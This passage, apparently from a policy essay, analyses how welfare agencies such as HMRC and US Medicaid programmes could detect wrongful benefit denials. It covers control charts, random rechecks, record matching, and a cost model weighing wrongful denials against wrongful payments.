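where *p̄* is total baseline calls divided by total active enquiries (6.45%), *n* is the week's active enquiries, and *s* measures how much more the rate varies than chance alone would explain. In the baseline, *s* is about 3.4. For the week of September 29 the limit is 9.2%, and the actual rate of 13.0% is far above it.

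That week began about two weeks before mid-October, when HMRC says it became aware of the need to act. The week's figures would have been complete only on October 5, so the Laney chart could have alerted HMRC about ten days sooner. HMRC opened 14,606 enquiries from October 6, 60% of the total, and immediately suspended payments in all but about 370 of them. If it had stopped when the chart alerted it, it would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions.

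There are good reasons to doubt this clean result. Six weeks is a short baseline, and two reasonable charts differ by four weeks. The number of active enquiries also grew tenfold between August 11 and September 29. Parents call only after a letter arrives or a payment fails to arrive, so each week's calls partly reflect enquiries from earlier weeks. Dividing the calls by the enquiries opened in the previous two weeks gives a rate of about 14% in August, 30% in the week of September 8 and 29% in the week of September 29. By that measure the jump came three weeks earlier, when there were only 141 calls, and the end of September doesn't stand out.

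Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the right series to monitor. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise. A call also doesn't show that a suspension was wrong. But the alarm would have justified phoning a hundred of the affected parents that week, which could have shown whether most still lived in Britain.

### Finding the people the charts can't show

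The random recheck is slow to raise an alarm. If the error rate doubled from 8% to 16%, a month's 100 cases would have about a 43% chance of reaching the threshold of 17 errors, and the chance of reaching it in at least one of three months would be about 80%. But the recheck also measures faults present since the first day, which no chart of the agency's own rates can do. A year's 1,200 cases give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

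American states had to combine case reviews with their test cases. CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Pilot Proposal Guidance* (2016) called for reviewers who were independent of the staff deciding eligibility and who would recalculate income by hand. But in that final round, states sampled medical claims that Medicaid or CHIP had paid, then reviewed the decision that had made each patient eligible, so the sample could not include refusals.

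Follow-up calls are both a check and a service. The agency texts everyone who hasn't replied, then spends an average of 20 minutes trying to phone each of the 40,000 before closing their cases. When HMRC made such calls in 2026, a separate team also checked how staff had handled every case.

Record matching can find people whom none of these checks reach. Agencies usually search outside records for people who are paid but seem not to qualify, but they can also search for people who seem to qualify but get nothing. Suppose the invented agency finds 30,000 such households in tax and school records. Interviewers visit 300 of them at random and find that 120 (40%) are entitled. The agency can then estimate that about 12,000 of the households are missing out, give or take 1,700.

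HMRC's late payroll check was a limited search of this kind. American states must try to renew Medicaid from wage data and other records before asking people to fill in forms. The share of renewals completed this way rose from about 30% to over 55% after April 2023, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Both checks help people who have already claimed. To find people who never applied, an agency needs another organisation's list and the legal power to use it. People with informal incomes may not be on any list. The agency should also keep the matched data away from its fraud team, or people may be afraid to answer.

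### Weighing a wrongful denial against a wrongful payment

How much the agency should spend depends on *k*, the harm of a wrongful denial relative to that of a wrongful payment of the same size. A fraud official who worries about money the agency can't recover might put *k* below 1, while an advocate who worries about missed meals and operations might put it above 10.

The agency has three options for the 40,000 people who don't reply. It can close their cases, phone them and close the cases of those it can't reach, or keep paying until it has proof that they don't qualify. Suppose each mistake lasts six months and involves €900, and that calls keep half of the 6,000 entitled people from losing their benefit. The table gives the total harm, including staff costs for the calls.

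| *k* | Close without calling | Call, then close | Keep paying |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | €1.1 million | €1.2 million | €30.6 million |
| 1 | €5.4 million | €3.4 million | €30.6 million |
| 4 | €21.6 million | €11.5 million | €30.6 million |
| 12 | €64.8 million | €33.1 million | €30.6 million |

Calling first is the best choice for any *k* between about 0.25 and 11. If the agency couldn't call, it would have to choose between closing the cases and paying everyone, and the better choice would depend on whether *k* was above or below about 5.7. So the official and the advocate could agree to call first even if they disagreed strongly about *k*.

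The result depends on how well the calls work. If they save only one entitled person in ten, *k* must be above about 1.2 for calling to be worthwhile. An agency could test the calls on a few thousand randomly chosen cases before paying for all 40,000.

### When to stop the system

The earlier rule for ending one family's payment also applies to a whole type of case. The agency should keep denying such cases only while the share of wrongful denials is below 1/(*k* + 1), which is 20% if *k* is 4.

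The agency should apply the rule to each group separately. In the payslip example, about 11% of all its denials are wrong, but about 34% of its denials of part-time workers are (assuming 8% of their other denials are wrong too). With *k* at 4, the agency should stop denying part-time workers and leave the rest of the system running. If it paid them during a four-week pause, about €48,000 would go to people who don't qualify and €25,000 to people who do. The pause does less harm than continuing if *k* is above about 1.9.

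Officials may object that a false alarm would waste money and delay other work. If the agency paused all non-response closures for four weeks, it would pay about €230,000 to people who weren't entitled to it. An alarm on the weekly chart should therefore prompt a quick recheck of the affected group, and a pause only if the recheck confirms the problem. A failed test case can block a software release without a recheck, because the delay does little harm if the old version still works.

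On August 30, 2023, CMS, the federal agency, required every state to check for the American renewal fault. Thirty states had reported it by September 21 and had to pause procedural terminations for the people affected, unless they could ensure that no eligible person lost cover. Nearly 500,000 people would regain cover, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). America's Essential Hospitals reports that an official warned repairs might take states several months.

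The stop was quick once regulators knew what to look for. But the renewal requirements had been in effect since 2014, and *Medicaid* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that CMS had previously failed to detect that states weren't complying with them. States have until December 31, 2026 to comply fully. The evidence they had to submit included complete renewal records for two sample households, far fewer than a good set of test cases would contain.

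HMRC had no such rule in 2025. After it became aware of the problem, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of October 20, more than in any other week.

An agency also needs a rule for restarting. Marks told Parliament in September that HMRC had ended the cautious first phase of its 2026 checks. But most of the new cases were still open in late July. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast, and proposes to make up some of the difference by looking further back for absences. Marks promises safeguards, including one for absences that predate a claim. It would still be sensible to treat the longer period as a new version of the system and try it on a small group first.

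### Who runs the checks and publishes the results

Agencies hold the data and can correct a fault the same day, which is an argument for letting them run the checks themselves. HMRC's experience shows the weakness of relying on agencies to do so. According to an MP's question, HMRC's data protection assessment had provided for weekly meetings to identify issues, and the minister, Tomlinson, confirmed that the department had ways to share weekly information. But an internal audit found that no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise. The National Audit Office reports that operational, analytical and policy staff had decided at a workshop to move the payroll check and lengthen the form.

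Contractors are also poorly placed to judge their own systems. Deloitte says it found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people in Michigan, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. Noon's lawyer, who hears of two or three denials a month under the same programme, couldn't get a meeting with officials to discuss the cause. The denials she hears about don't prove a systemic fault, but an outside auditor with access to the records could determine whether there is one.

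The agency could reasonably run the weekly charts and phone calls, while outsiders write the test answers and draw the recheck sample. One named official should have the power to pause denials, and should have to explain in writing any decision not to pause them after an alarm.

There is a similar disagreement about whether to publish the figures. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that comparable state figures, released within months, let advocates press the worst performers to improve. Tomlinson said HMRC doesn't routinely publish its weekly information. Officials may fear that people will misread a noisy rate, or that fraudsters will learn how to avoid checks. But monthly counts of denials, unanswered letters, recheck errors and alarms would do little to help fraudsters. The agency could keep its fraud-model thresholds secret. It could also withhold some of the test cases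 so that developers can't write software just to pass them.

The agency should also publish the *k* behind its rules, because every rule for ending payments implies a value of *k*. Legislators may want a different value, but they can't debate one the agency has never stated.
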